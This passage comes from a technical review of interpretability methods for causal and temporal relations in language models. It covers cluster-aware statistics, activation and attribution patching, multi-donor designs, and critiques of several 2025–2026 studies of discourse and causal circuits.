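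For example, suppose a model has an accuracy of 80% on 800 sentences from 100 event pairs. The usual standard error is 1.4 percentage points, but with ρ = 0.5 the correct one is 3.0, the same as for 178 independent sentences. The usual figure is then 53% too small, which is a realistic error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

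Resampling gives the same protection without a formula. The analyst draws event pairs at random with replacement, keeps all eight sentences for each pair drawn, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters this way and can also estimate how many items a comparison needs.

Comparisons between conditions should also use the same event pairs. If logit differences under two conditions each have a standard deviation of 2 across event pairs and correlate at 0.8, the difference between the conditions has a variance of 4 + 4 − 2 × 0.8 × 4 = 1.6, compared with 8 if each condition used different events. The paired design therefore needs only a fifth as many event pairs per condition for the same precision.

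A perfect score on a small set is consistent with a true accuracy well below 100%. When all n trials succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is n / (n + 1.96²). For 20 out of 20, this is 20 / 23.84, or about 0.84. A feature that was right on 84% of event pairs would get 20 in a row right about 3% of the time.

| Event pairs, all correct | Lower end of the interval |
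|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.93 |
| 73 | 0.95 |
| 380 | 0.99 |

Searching through many features increases the number of event pairs needed. If a dictionary has 16,384 features and each unrelated feature is equally likely to rise or fall when the relation reverses, about 16 would be expected to move in the predicted direction on all of 10 event pairs by chance. With 20 event pairs, the expected number is about 0.02. Real features don't fit this assumption as neatly because many respond to the same surface cues, so features chosen on one set of event pairs still need testing on another.

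### What a dataset description should report

- The number of event pairs, and how common their words are
- Who or what wrote the sentences, and how many candidates each check removed
- The relation direction, order of mention, connective and clause order of every sentence
- The tokenizer, and the tokens or regions at which the sentences line up
- The question that labelers answered, how often they agreed, and what happened to disputed items
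- The model's accuracy before any filtering, the scoring rule, and whether the filter dropped single sentences or whole sets
- The scores of the word, position and short-sequence classifiers, and of an untrained model
- The event pairs, connectives and constructions that appear only in the test set
- Results for each connective and construction, with uncertainty calculated over event pairs

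## Patching activations between the sentences of a pair

A unit can follow the relation perfectly and still have no influence on the model's answers. Activation patching tests for that influence.

Take "The alarm rang before the lights failed" as the recipient and "The lights failed before the alarm rang" as the donor, each followed by "Which happened first?" The measure is the logit difference, here the model's score for "alarm" minus its score for "lights". *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes a patch as two prompts and three runs:

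1. Run the model on the donor and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the recipient.
3. Run it on the recipient again, but replace one activation with the donor's activation from the same place, and let the model compute everything after it as usual.

That place, called the site of the patch, is usually one layer at one token position, or a single component there, such as an attention head, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers repeat the third run for every site they want to test, and repeat the whole procedure for many sentence pairs.

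A normalised score puts the results for different pairs on one scale:

score = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is a logit difference. If the logit difference is 2.0 for the recipient, −1.5 for the donor and −0.8 for the patched run, the score is (−0.8 − 2.0) / (−1.5 − 2.0) = 0.8. The patch has moved the logit difference 80% of the way from the recipient's value to the donor's.

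Two kinds of site have known scores, so they can be used to test the code. With "The alarm rang after the lights failed" as the donor, the first three words match the recipient's, so patching at any of them must give a score of exactly 0. Patching the last layer at the last token must give exactly 1, because the model computes its answer from that activation alone.

The choice of donor determines which components patching can identify. Both sentences in this pair come with the same question, so patching between the two prompts cannot identify a component that detects questions about time.

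### Reading the score

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer logit differences to probabilities because model components add to the logits more or less directly. Adding 2 to one answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

The logit difference can also make a patch that only does damage look successful. If a patch destroys all information about the order of events, so that the model scores "alarm" and "lights" equally, the logit difference is 0. With the numbers above, the normalised score is then (0 − 2.0) / (−3.5) = 0.57. The patch appears to have transferred more than half of the effect, although the donor contributed nothing useful. Checking the two answers separately helps, since a patch that carries information should raise the score for "lights", not just lower the score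 for "alarm".

Small denominators can also make scores misleading. Suppose the model is barely right on a second pair, with the recipient at 0.1 and the donor at −0.1. If a patch moves the recipient to −0.5, the score is −0.6 / −0.2 = 3.0. Averaging this with the 0.8 from the first pair gives 1.9, which describes neither pair. One remedy is to sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, which gives 3.4 / 3.7 = 0.92. Another is to drop the uncertain pairs. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) keep only pairs that the model answers correctly with logit differences above 1 or below −1, so every denominator is at least 2 in magnitude when the two answers differ.

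Patching in one direction can miss a component that patching in the other would find. Suppose two components both encode the order of events, and the model answers "alarm" if either encodes the alarm as first. Patching one of them from a lights-first donor into an alarm-first recipient changes nothing, because the other still encodes the alarm as first. Patching one from an alarm-first donor into a lights-first recipient does change the answer. If the model answers "alarm" only when both components encode the alarm as first, the results are reversed. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these two cases as OR and AND gates. Nobody knows beforehand which kind a model has, so every pair should be patched in both directions.

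### Estimating patches from gradients

An exact patch takes one run per site. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each of them on 100 pairs takes 14,400 runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the sites from one backward pass, which computes how the logit difference would respond to a tiny change in each activation:

attribution score = g · δ

Here δ is the donor's activation minus the recipient's at that site, and g is the gradient of the logit difference at the recipient's activation. The formula treats this gradient as constant between the two activations.

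The estimate is poor when the slope changes between the two sentences' activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimates with exact patches for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of true effects. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution score, which understated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Most of the error came from non-linear steps later in the network, so it is hard to detect by inspecting only the patched component.

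Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the next term of the expansion:

corrected score = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, and computing the extra term takes one more backward pass. On a names task like the one with Nick and John, adding the term cut the error for GPT-2 from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. But the one-step correction can overshoot. For Pythia-410M on the same task, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, and using five steps brought the error down only to 18%.

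The size of the extra term relative to the first helps identify inaccurate estimates. On Pythia-410M, flagging estimates where this ratio was above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

Exact patches on a few components may be enough to correct the remaining errors in attribution scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2. In other models the scores may be useless. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and exact effects in the robot-control model π0.5 (r = 0.089). Attribution scores are useful for shortlisting sites, but any claim about a particular site must be tested with exact patches.

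### Three donors for one recipient

Patching between "alarm before lights" and "lights before alarm" changes both the relation and the order of mention, so either could cause a flipped answer. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the same recipient and using each of the other three sentences from the original alarm set as a donor.

The recipient sentence is "The alarm rang before the lights failed", and the model answers "alarm" without a patch. The last three columns show its answer after patching a site that carries only the named property.

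| Donor | Connective | Order of mention | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights failed before the alarm rang. | alarm | **lights** | **lights** |
| The alarm rang after the lights failed. | **lights** | alarm | **lights** |
| The lights failed after the alarm rang. | **lights** | **lights** | alarm |

In the first row, the donor and recipient both use "before", so patching a connective site changes nothing. Patching a site for order of mention puts the lights first but keeps the recipient's "before", which together mean that the lights failed first. In the second row, both sentences mention the alarm first, so patching flips the answer only at the connective and relation sites.

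The third donor is the most informative because it describes the same order of events as the recipient in different words. Patching a relation site leaves the answer as "alarm" because the site has the same value in both sentences. Patching a connective site puts "after" into a sentence that mentions the alarm first, which changes the answer to "lights". Patching a site for order of mention also changes the answer to "lights".

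An unchanged answer in the third row is evidence for a relation only if the first two donors flipped the answer. If they didn't, the patched site may have no influence on the answer.

The table applies to sites in the question, whose words are the same in all four versions. Patches at earlier sites mix several effects. At the word "before", a left-to-right model has already processed the first event, so the activation there can carry order of mention as well as the connective. Patching at the word "alarm" in an early layer swaps the event, so the model processes something like "The lights rang before the lights failed".

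Mueller and colleagues ran a similar test on the task with Nick and John. Four attention heads in GPT-2 lower the score of the person who does the giving, and earlier work had found that these heads use both that person's name and the name's position. The donor sentences reversed the name, the position or both. When the researchers matched whole heads to the two signals, the best match assigned position to three heads and the name to the fourth. Smaller parts of the heads' activations matched the signals even better.

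Real patches often move the logit difference without flipping the answer. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the drops that the three donors cause, in the order of the table. If the effects of the three properties simply add up, each drop is the sum of two of them:

d₁ = mention + relation

d₂ = connective + relation

d₃ = mention + connective

The relation's share is therefore ½(d₁ + d₂ − d₃), and the other two shares follow in the same way. Drops of 2.8, 2.6 and 0.2 give 2.6 for the relation, 0.2 for order of mention and 0 for the connective. This calculation needs the raw drops because the third donor has the same answer as the recipient, so its normalised score would have a denominator near zero.

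As in the original four alarm sentences, "before" always appears with chronological order here, so patching a site that encodes chronological order has the same effect as patching one that encodes the connective. A donor with the "before" clause first, such as "Before the lights failed, the alarm rang", can distinguish the two sites. It has the recipient's connective but is not in chronological order, so patching from it flips the answer at a chronological-order site but doesn't change it at a connective site.

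### Sites that carry both cues

A site may carry the connective and the order of mention separately, without combining them into a relation. Such a site gives the same three results as a site that carries the relation. The first donor changes one cue and the second donor changes the other, and in each case the later layers produce "lights". The third donor changes both cues, the changes cancel, and the answer remains "alarm".

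The fronted donor also helps here. It supplies "before" with the lights mentioned first, while the recipient keeps its own clause order, so patching the two-cue site gives "lights" and patching a relation site gives "alarm". But if the site carries both order of mention and chronological order, no choice of donor can distinguish it from a relation site. Those two properties together determine the relation in every wording, so copying the whole activation always copies the donor's relation too.

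Patching only part of the activation can. For a direction v of length 1, the new activation is:

a_new = a_recipient + (δ · v) v

This gives the recipient the donor's value along v and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Arora and colleagues used the same operation to compare directions found by probes and other methods. With "The lights failed after the alarm rang" as the donor, patching only the direction for chronological order at a two-cue site should flip the answer. Patching any direction at a relation site should not flip it, because the donor and recipient match in the only property the model uses there.

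Patching only part of an activation can separate properties that patching the whole activation would copy together. In the multiple-choice task described earlier, Mueller and colleagues tried to change where Gemma-2 2B located the answer without copying the answer's letter. Averaged over layers and sets of altered prompts, patching whole activations gave the predicted result 44% of the time, compared with 77% for patching a learned set of directions.

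Attribution scores can also fail badly at two-cue sites. In a toy case, the logit difference is 2 × m × c, where m and c are a site's values for order of mention and the connective. Both are +1 for the recipient and −1 for the third donor. Moving a fraction t of the way from the recipient's values to the donor's gives a logit difference of 2(1 − 2t)², which starts at 2, falls to 0 halfway and returns to 2. The full patch therefore has no effect, but the slope at the start is −8, so the attribution score predicts a drop from 2 to −6. Zhang and Wang's warning ratio is 1 in this case, and their correction happens to be exact. Real networks are more complicated, so the third donor always requires exact patches.

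A site that carries the answer word "alarm" or "lights" will also pass the three-donor test, and sites at the last token in late layers are likely to carry it. To separate the answer from the relation, researchers can add two donors that end with "Which happened last?" while the recipient still ends with "Which happened first?"

| Donor, followed by "Which happened last?" | Relation site | Answer site | Question site |
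|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm rang before the lights failed. | alarm | **lights** | **lights** |
| The lights failed before the alarm rang. | **lights** | alarm | **lights** |

The last column is for a site that carries only information about which question the prompt asks. Without the second donor, this site would look the same as an answer site.

### Backup components

A site can matter even when patching it gives a low score, because other components can make up for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

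The repair is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70%, which leaves about 30% of the original effect visible. The backups are much harder to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone barely separated the backups from the rest, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed scored 0.94. Patching several sites together is therefore worth the extra runs when single patches show little effect.

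*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that certain heads already counteract the main ones in the undisturbed model, so some of the apparent repair may not be a reaction to the patch. Either way, the drop from one patch can understate what the site contributes. The three-donor test is still valid if this shrinks all three drops by the same proportion, but that isn't guaranteed.

### States that the model never produces itself

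Patching can also put a model into a state that no sentence would produce. A whole donor activation is natural on its own, but after the patch it sits among activations from a different sentence. When only the component along one direction is patched, the new activation may itself be unlike any the model computes on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its center.

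Such a state is harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers, but it is a problem if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use. Grant and colleagues built a toy network in which a patch changed one example from class B to class A, as a researcher would hope, but only through a unit that was inactive on every natural example of either class.

To measure how well researchers could spot patches that succeed for the wrong reason, Liu and Chen planted hidden routes in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on all the test prompts, so any patch that needed them to succeed was a false success. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", the false successes produced activations closer to the natural ones than the genuine successes did, by two common measures of distance.

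Liu and Chen's test keeps each later unit within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified models, every successful whole-activation patch passed. This is only partly reassuring, because on the planted routes the test caught 80 to 94% of the false successes that pushed single units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that combined ordinary values in an unusual way.

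Minimal pairs are a fairly safe source of activations to patch in. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends making the second prompt by replacing tokens, and reports tentative evidence that some other forms of corruption make models behave abnormally. Grant and colleagues advise researchers to report how much patched activations differ from natural ones and to repeat the patch in other contexts. For causal and temporal relations, those contexts would be new event pairs and wordings.

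### Learned directions that fit too much

Distributed alignment search optimises its direction to produce the desired answers, so it will use any route that produces them. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with the more visible kinds of planted route, 81 to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task depended mostly on those routes. A high success rate in that setting therefore gave no evidence about the model's normal mechanism.

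More flexible methods are worse because they can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. They also trained such maps on Pythia models with random weights, and reached 100% accuracy at changing the answer on a task about names even though the models had learned nothing. A researcher using this method could therefore appear to find a representation of temporal order in an untrained model.

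Learned directions can still be informative despite this result. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy over the course of training roughly followed the model's own. The flexible maps also failed on names absent from their training data. A search for a relation should therefore be linear, use few directions, and be tested on event pairs and connectives that were not used to train it. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, or using CausalGym's arbitrary-word control, shows how much of the success comes from the method alone. Linearity is only a partial safeguard, since Sutter and colleagues' linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did.

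As another check, a researcher can train a direction on the first two donors, which reverse the relation, and then patch along it from the third, "The lights failed after the alarm rang". The answer should not change. If it does, the direction captures a cue that happens to affect the answer.

### Random sites and averages

Reports of a successful patch usually compare it with a random one, but some random controls are too easy to beat. Arora and colleagues included a random direction in their comparison, and its average effect was at most 0.05 in log odds for every model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any given direction, so nearly any sensible method will do better. A control that is harder to beat is to patch whole sites of the same kind, such as other heads in the same layer or other tokens in the question.

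The control should also repeat the search, so that the best of 144 heads is compared with the best of 144 random directions or sites, not with their average.

Mueller and colleagues compared whole circuits with random ones. On a scale where 0 means that a circuit behaves just like the full model, random circuits in GPT-2 scored 0.75 on the names task. Circuits from attribution patching scored 0.03 when the method used altered prompts as donors, and 0.29 when it used average activations. Part of the difference between 0.03 and 0.29 arises because the scoring also used altered prompts.

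An average success rate can also hide the fact that a site carries only part of the relation. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to decide whether "(A and B) or C" was true, where A, B and C were simple comparisons. At one site, patching gave the predicted answer 78% of the time. When they sorted the inputs by which patches worked, one large group consisted mainly of inputs where "A and B" was false, so that C alone decided the answer. A site that carried only C would be right about 81% of the time on random inputs, so this site may carry C rather than a noisy representation of the final answer.

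The same could happen with "before" and "after". Patching a site might work perfectly when the connective is in the middle of the sentence and fail when it is at the front. Averaging over a balanced set would then make it look as if the model represents the relation weakly everywhere. Scoring each combination of donor and recipient wording separately would reveal the pattern.

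## Studies of how models encode causal relations

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 use sentence pairs to look for causal relations inside language models. One replaces the connective and offers a new continuation, one switches between "so" and "yet", and one uses questions about whether an effect brought about its own cause. None of them varies the relation and the wording independently as fully as the eight alarm sentences do, so the interpretation of each result depends heavily on how the study edited its sentences.

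### A new connective and a new continuation

For *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan built the Completion under Discourse Relation (CUDR) corpus. A discourse relation is a link in meaning between two stretches of text, such as a reason, a contrast or a sequence. To make each item, they took two linked stretches from an annotated text, replaced the connective between them, and added a second continuation that suits the new connective. The prompt contains both continuations, and the model has to choose one.

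In one item, a fisherman notices some people. After "then", the right continuation is that a warship went to retrieve them. After "because", it is that he heard their laughter nearby. Replacing "then" with "because" changes several things at once. The noticing happens first in the "then" version and second in the "because" version, which also states a cause and pairs the noticing with a different event.

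GPT-4o-mini wrote the new continuations. Miao and Kan checked 40 of them and found all of them valid. Another 65 that they wrote by hand gave similar results.

The corpus lists one fixed connective and five replacements for each relation. For a reason, marked by "because", the replacements are "so", "however", "by comparison", "for example" and "in other words". Only "so" reverses the direction of the relation. Likewise, "because" reverses "so", and "then" and "previously" reverse each other. These four contrasts are the most useful for studying direction, because the first event stays in place and only the connective determines whether the model should pick its cause or its effect, or what came before or after it. BCOPA-CE works on the same principle.

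However, Miao and Kan average over all five replacements, so their result for "because" mostly reflects how the model distinguishes a reason from a contrast, an example or a restatement.

### Circuits of about 200 edges

GPT-2 medium, the main model in the study, could not do the task at first. After some training on the prompt format, it chose correctly on 46% of the original prompts and 58% of the edited ones. Miao and Kan then fine-tuned it on half of the items from the Penn Discourse Treebank, which raised its accuracy to 80% on both. Their findings therefore describe a model trained specifically on these connectives, and may be weak evidence of what GPT-2 learned from ordinary text.

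They used the original prompt as the donor and the edited prompt as the recipient, and estimated the effect of patching each edge, a connection that carries one component's output to a later component. For each relation, they averaged these attribution scores over 32 items and patched the edges whose averages had the largest absolute values.

About 200 edges, or 0.2% of the model's connections, were enough for roughly 90% faithfulness, which is the patched logit difference divided by the full model's logit difference on the original prompt. The same number of random edges gave almost no faithfulness, and random edges only began to help beyond 1,000 edges. As a second baseline, Miao and Kan used a circuit for completing names, from a task like the one with Nick and John, and its faithfulness levelled off at about 50%.

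That 50% is more impressive than it looks, because faithfulness does not start at zero. Before any patching, the model prefers the other answer, so the measure starts far below zero. The average logit differences were 7.07 on the original prompts and 6.59, in favour of the other continuation, on the edited ones. A faithfulness of f therefore corresponds to this value of the normalised patching score, which runs from 0 for the recipient to 1 for the donor:

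score = (7.07 f + 6.59) / (7.07 + 6.59)

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Approximate normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| no patch | −93% | 0 |
| name completion | 50% | 0.74 |
| discourse relation | 90% | 0.95 |

The conversion is approximate because it uses averages over all relations. Even so, the circuit for name completion, a task without any discourse relation, moved the output about three quarters of the way, although it shares only about 20 edges with the discourse circuits. It did as well as the discourse circuits or better for the relations marked by "and" and "in other words". The gap between it and the discourse circuits was larger for reasons and results, so the circuits for these two relations contain something that the name-completion circuit lacks.

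A high-ranking edge may carry something other than the relation. In the template Miao and Kan print, both prompts list the original continuation first. If the whole corpus follows this template, the right answer is always the first option in the donor and the second in the recipient, so an edge that carries "choose the first option" will rank as high as one that carries the relation. Shuffling the options would remove this cue.

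The continuations may also contain cues that reveal the answer. GPT-4o-mini had instructions to include negation or a contrastive signal when the new relation was a comparison, and concrete details when it was an example. A model could learn to match "however" with a continuation containing "not" and ignore the first clause. Hiding the first clause and measuring how far accuracy stays above 50% would show how much models rely on these cues. Such reliance could also partly explain why the discourse circuits overlap heavily with a circuit for negation.

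Any two of the relation circuits shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 edges. The amount of overlap did not predict how well one relation's circuit worked on another relation (r = −0.007). For the reason and result relations, a merged circuit did as well as the two separate ones or better. Miao and Kan suggest that the separate circuits overfit, since the model was weaker on these relations. These results do not show how the model represents causal direction, because the same edges could carry "the first event is the cause" in one sentence and "the first event is the effect" in another.

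### Transfer between annotation frameworks

Linguists have several rival frameworks for labelling discourse relations, and the corpus draws on three of them. Miao and Kan also tested whether circuits found on one source work on others.

| Source | Framework and texts | Relations | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Discourse Treebank | its own framework, *Wall Street Journal* articles | 13 | 11,843 |
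| GDTB | the same framework, 16 spoken and written genres | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM-RST | Rhetorical Structure Theory, from the same collection as GDTB | 17 | 6,805 |
| SDRT | Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, chat between players of a board game | 10 | 3,853 |

With about 200 edges, circuits found on the newspaper articles did nearly as well on the other three sources as circuits found on those sources. The game chat was the hardest, with a faithfulness of only 50% after 100 edges. In one chat item, a player writes "yay!!!!!" because they no longer care who wins. The circuit found on the chat handled this item with 30 edges, but the newspaper circuit failed.

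Miao and Kan conclude that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations across frameworks. But the frameworks share their connectives in this corpus, which weakens that conclusion considerably, because a circuit that detects "because" and "so" would transfer just as well as one that represents reasons and results. To write the new items, they mapped every label to one from the Penn treebank and used the connectives assigned to that label. The 17 labels from Rhetorical Structure Theory collapse into 9, and five of the 17, including justification, evidence and motivation, become "because". The 10 chat labels collapse into 8. The same model then wrote the continuations from the same instructions.

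The sources are also less independent than they appear in the table. Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024) made the GDTB treebank by converting the existing Rhetorical Structure Theory annotation of the same texts. Where the conversion allowed several labels, they mostly used a classifier trained on the Penn treebank to choose one, though they corrected the test portion by hand.

Liu and colleagues found that relation classifiers lose substantial accuracy when they move from the newspaper articles to the newer genres. The circuits still work in the newer genres despite these differences in the texts, so they carry over to new topics and styles. A simple test of whether they also carry over to new wordings would be to apply the circuit found with "because" and "so" to pairs written with "since" and "as a result".

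### "So" and "yet" with two possible answers

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, chose a much narrower contrast. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B fill a blank with "able" or "unable". The answer is "able" in "John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam", but "unable" if "yet" replaces "so". They call the first relation causation and the second antithesis, meaning the outcome goes against what the first clause leads one to expect. GPT-4o wrote the pairs from a few handmade examples. Bhattacharyya and Wein trained probes on 130 pairs and used 30 others, which they checked by hand, for testing.

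If all the sentences were like John's, "able" would always be the correct answer after "so", and the connective could not be distinguished from the answer. They therefore added first clauses that make failure likely, and versions of each clause with "not".

| First clause | Answer after "so" | Answer after "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able | unable |
| John did not study hard | unable | able |
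| She breaks rules | unable | able |
| She did not break rules | able | unable |

In the notation of the alarm set, K is +1 for "so" and −1 for "yet". P is +1 if the first clause makes success likely and −1 if it makes failure likely. A is +1 for "able" and −1 for "unable". In every sentence, A = K × P, and neither K nor P alone predicts the answer. A component that follows A across the whole set therefore cannot be a detector for "so". Because every completed sentence is believable, this design mostly avoids the plausibility problem that comes with swapping cause and effect.

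The relation, however, is confounded with the connective. "So" always marks causation and "yet" always marks antithesis, so the relation equals K in every sentence. Comparing sentences within this set therefore cannot distinguish a feature for causation from a detector for the word "so". The cause also always comes first, so the direction of the relation never varies. Adding sentences such as "He was able to pass because he studied hard" would help with both problems. Replacing "so" with "therefore" and "yet" with "but" in some sentences would also help.

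The models seem to combine two cues: the connective and whether the verb is positive or negative. Bhattacharyya and Wein calculated each token's contribution to the answer and found that "so" favoured "able" after positive verbs, while "yet" favoured it after negative ones. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama reached an F1 score of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

Llama also showed signs of using shortcuts. On sentences with positive verbs, it tended to overuse "able" when there was no "not", and "unable" when there was. The worked examples in the prompt can create another shortcut. In the example prompt that Bhattacharyya and Wein print, the answer is "able" for both "so" sentences and "unable" for both "yet" sentences. Llama did perfectly when the examples matched the test sentence in having or lacking "not", but it could have done this by copying the answer that went with the connective.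 Their main experiments used prompts with worked examples, so this shortcut could have affected the results.

### Which layers change the answer

Bhattacharyya and Wein patched activations at the connective and at the last token of the prompt, using only sentences that the model answered correctly. Llama's answer changed when they patched the attention output of early to middle layers at the connective, or of later middle layers at the last token. Patching a layer's whole output at the last token began to flip the answer at around layer 15 of 32. Patching the MLP, the other main component of each layer, had little effect at either place.

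They interpret this to mean that early layers encode the local meaning of "so" or "yet" and middle layers then combine it with the rest of the sentence. A second set of patches, in which the donor and the recipient had the same connective and differed only in "not", makes that interpretation less certain. In one pair, both sentences used "so" to state a causal relation, but the right answers were opposite. Bhattacharyya and Wein report similar patterns across layers.

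Patching a site that carries only the relation should not change the answer in that second test, since the donor and the recipient have the same relation. If patching a site flips the answer in both tests, the site carries either the answer itself or both the relation and whether the first clause makes success likely. Even the connective can be such a site, because its activation can carry that information about the first clause as well as the relation.

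They also argue that swapping activations in the higher layers cannot reverse the output, because those layers only pass the decision on. This may well be true of a single attention output, or of any late patch at the connective, but it cannot be true of a layer's whole output at the last token, because copying the final layer's output there always reproduces the donor's answer.

Bhattacharyya and Wein's probes for "able" against "unable" worked best at the connective in layers 8 to 16, though two attention heads in layer 3 already gave near-perfect scores. Among sentences with positive verbs and no "not", a probe could reach that score by recognising "so". The probe would have to combine the connective with the clause only if its training and test sentences included all the verb conditions. Bhattacharyya and Wein also mention heads in layers 6 and 7 that scored above 0.5, though guessing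 would score 0.5.

The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push towards "unable" whatever the right answer was, and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 towards "able". In a dataset where "able" was usually right, the second group would appear to represent causal relations, which is a practical reason to balance the answers.

Finally, Bhattacharyya and Wein compared the 1,000 edges with the highest attribution scores in different conditions.

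| Comparison | Shared edges |
|---|---|
| prompts without and with worked examples | 51% |
| the same comparison, negative verbs | 33.9% |
| positive and negative verbs, no worked examples | 60.8% |
| positive and negative verbs, two worked examples per class | 79.4% |

They take the 51% overlap as a sign of a stable core of connections. Two random sets of 1,000 edges in a model this size would share almost none, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But all four conditions use the same two answer words and nearly the same sentence frame, and the edges that process those would be shared however the model represents the relation. The ranking also used absolute scores, so an edge that pushes the model towards the right answer in one condition and the wrong answer in another still counts as shared.

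Two other comparisons would make the percentages easier to judge. The overlap between two random halves of the same condition would set a realistic ceiling. If the overlap with an unrelated task that also ends in "able" or "unable" were close to 60%, the shared edges would have little to do with causation.

### A probe that disagrees with the spoken answer

Ding and Zhang make the strongest claim of the three studies, that models often represent the correct causal answer but fail to output it. They tested nine instruction-tuned models with up to 72 billion parameters on 80 CLadder items that contradict common sense, such as one set in a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained on ordinary CLadder items was at least 96.9% accurate on every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were correct between 35.0% and 52.5% of the time.

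The two accuracies measure different things, however. Ding and Zhang paired each question about whether a cause produced its effect with a reversed question about whether the effect produced the cause, and the probe had to tell the two apart. The 80 items therefore gave 160 prompts, which is why several of the probe's scores are 0.994 (159 out of 160, a figure that is impossible with 80). The model's stated answers were scored against CLadder's answer key, in which 47.5% of the answers are yes.

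A probe can tell forward questions from reversed ones without using the causal relation. If the story mentions smoking before cancer, only the forward question repeats that order. The forward question also puts the usual cause first. Both cues remain in a story where smoking prevents cancer, since smoking still acts on cancer. A probe that had learned either cue on ordinary items would therefore keep working on items that contradict common sense.

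Ding and Zhang trained the probe on each kind of item and tested it on the other, and got scores of 0.969 and 0.975. They take this symmetry as evidence that the probe doesn't rely on a surface cue, but these two cues would also produce it. They acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question format.

Their control with arbitrary labels has the same limitation. They gave each combination of cause and effect a random label, shared by its forward and reversed questions, and the probe's average accuracy fell to between 0.64 and 0.69. This shows that the probe had not simply memorised which events appeared. The control cannot rule out that the probe relied on a cue that differs between the forward and reversed questions, because both questions always had the same random label.

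Qwen2.5-7B's stated answers were close to guessing, with 53.7% correct on the ordinary items and 50.0% on the others. The answers therefore do not clearly revert to common sense either, since a model that always gave the commonsense answer would be right on nearly all the ordinary items and wrong on nearly all the others. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly low accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 52.1% on nearly 10,000 new CLadder questions of all kinds.

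Accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. On the items that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5-7B was correct 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused the other, and 98.8% of the time when choosing between two arrows pointing in opposite directions. Ding and Zhang conclude that the weakness lies in the yes-or-no answer. But if smoking prevents lung cancer in the story, "no" is a sensible answer to "Did smoking cause lung cancer?", whereas choosing an arrow only requires identifying which thing acts on the other.

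The correct arrow was also always option A in their analysis of token probabilities. A preference for "A" cannot fully explain the results, since Qwen2.5-7B scored below 40% on another format in which A was always right. Swapping the options would still be an easy way to test for this preference.

### The benchmark under the pairs

CLadder generates its questions from templates, and Clarke and colleagues found that these templates give away the answers. A random forest (a classifier built from decision trees) scored 87% using surface properties of the text. A solver can answer one common type of question by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points when Clarke and colleagues removed the background and the description of what causes what, which formal causal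 reasoning requires.

If a model hardly uses the sentences that describe the causal structure, editing those sentences will hardly change its answer, and patching between the two versions will have almost no effect. Researchers who build minimal pairs on CLadder should first confirm that the model's answer depends on the words they edit.

*Caliper* (2026) rewords items from the same benchmark without changing their causal structure. Accuracy falls, including for four models with 70 to 671 billion parameters. The drop is largest for stories about familiar subjects and disappears for items with nonsense words. The familiar wording evidently helped the models, which is another reason to train and test probes on nonsense items as well as ordinary ones.

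### Removing a direction fitted to the pairs

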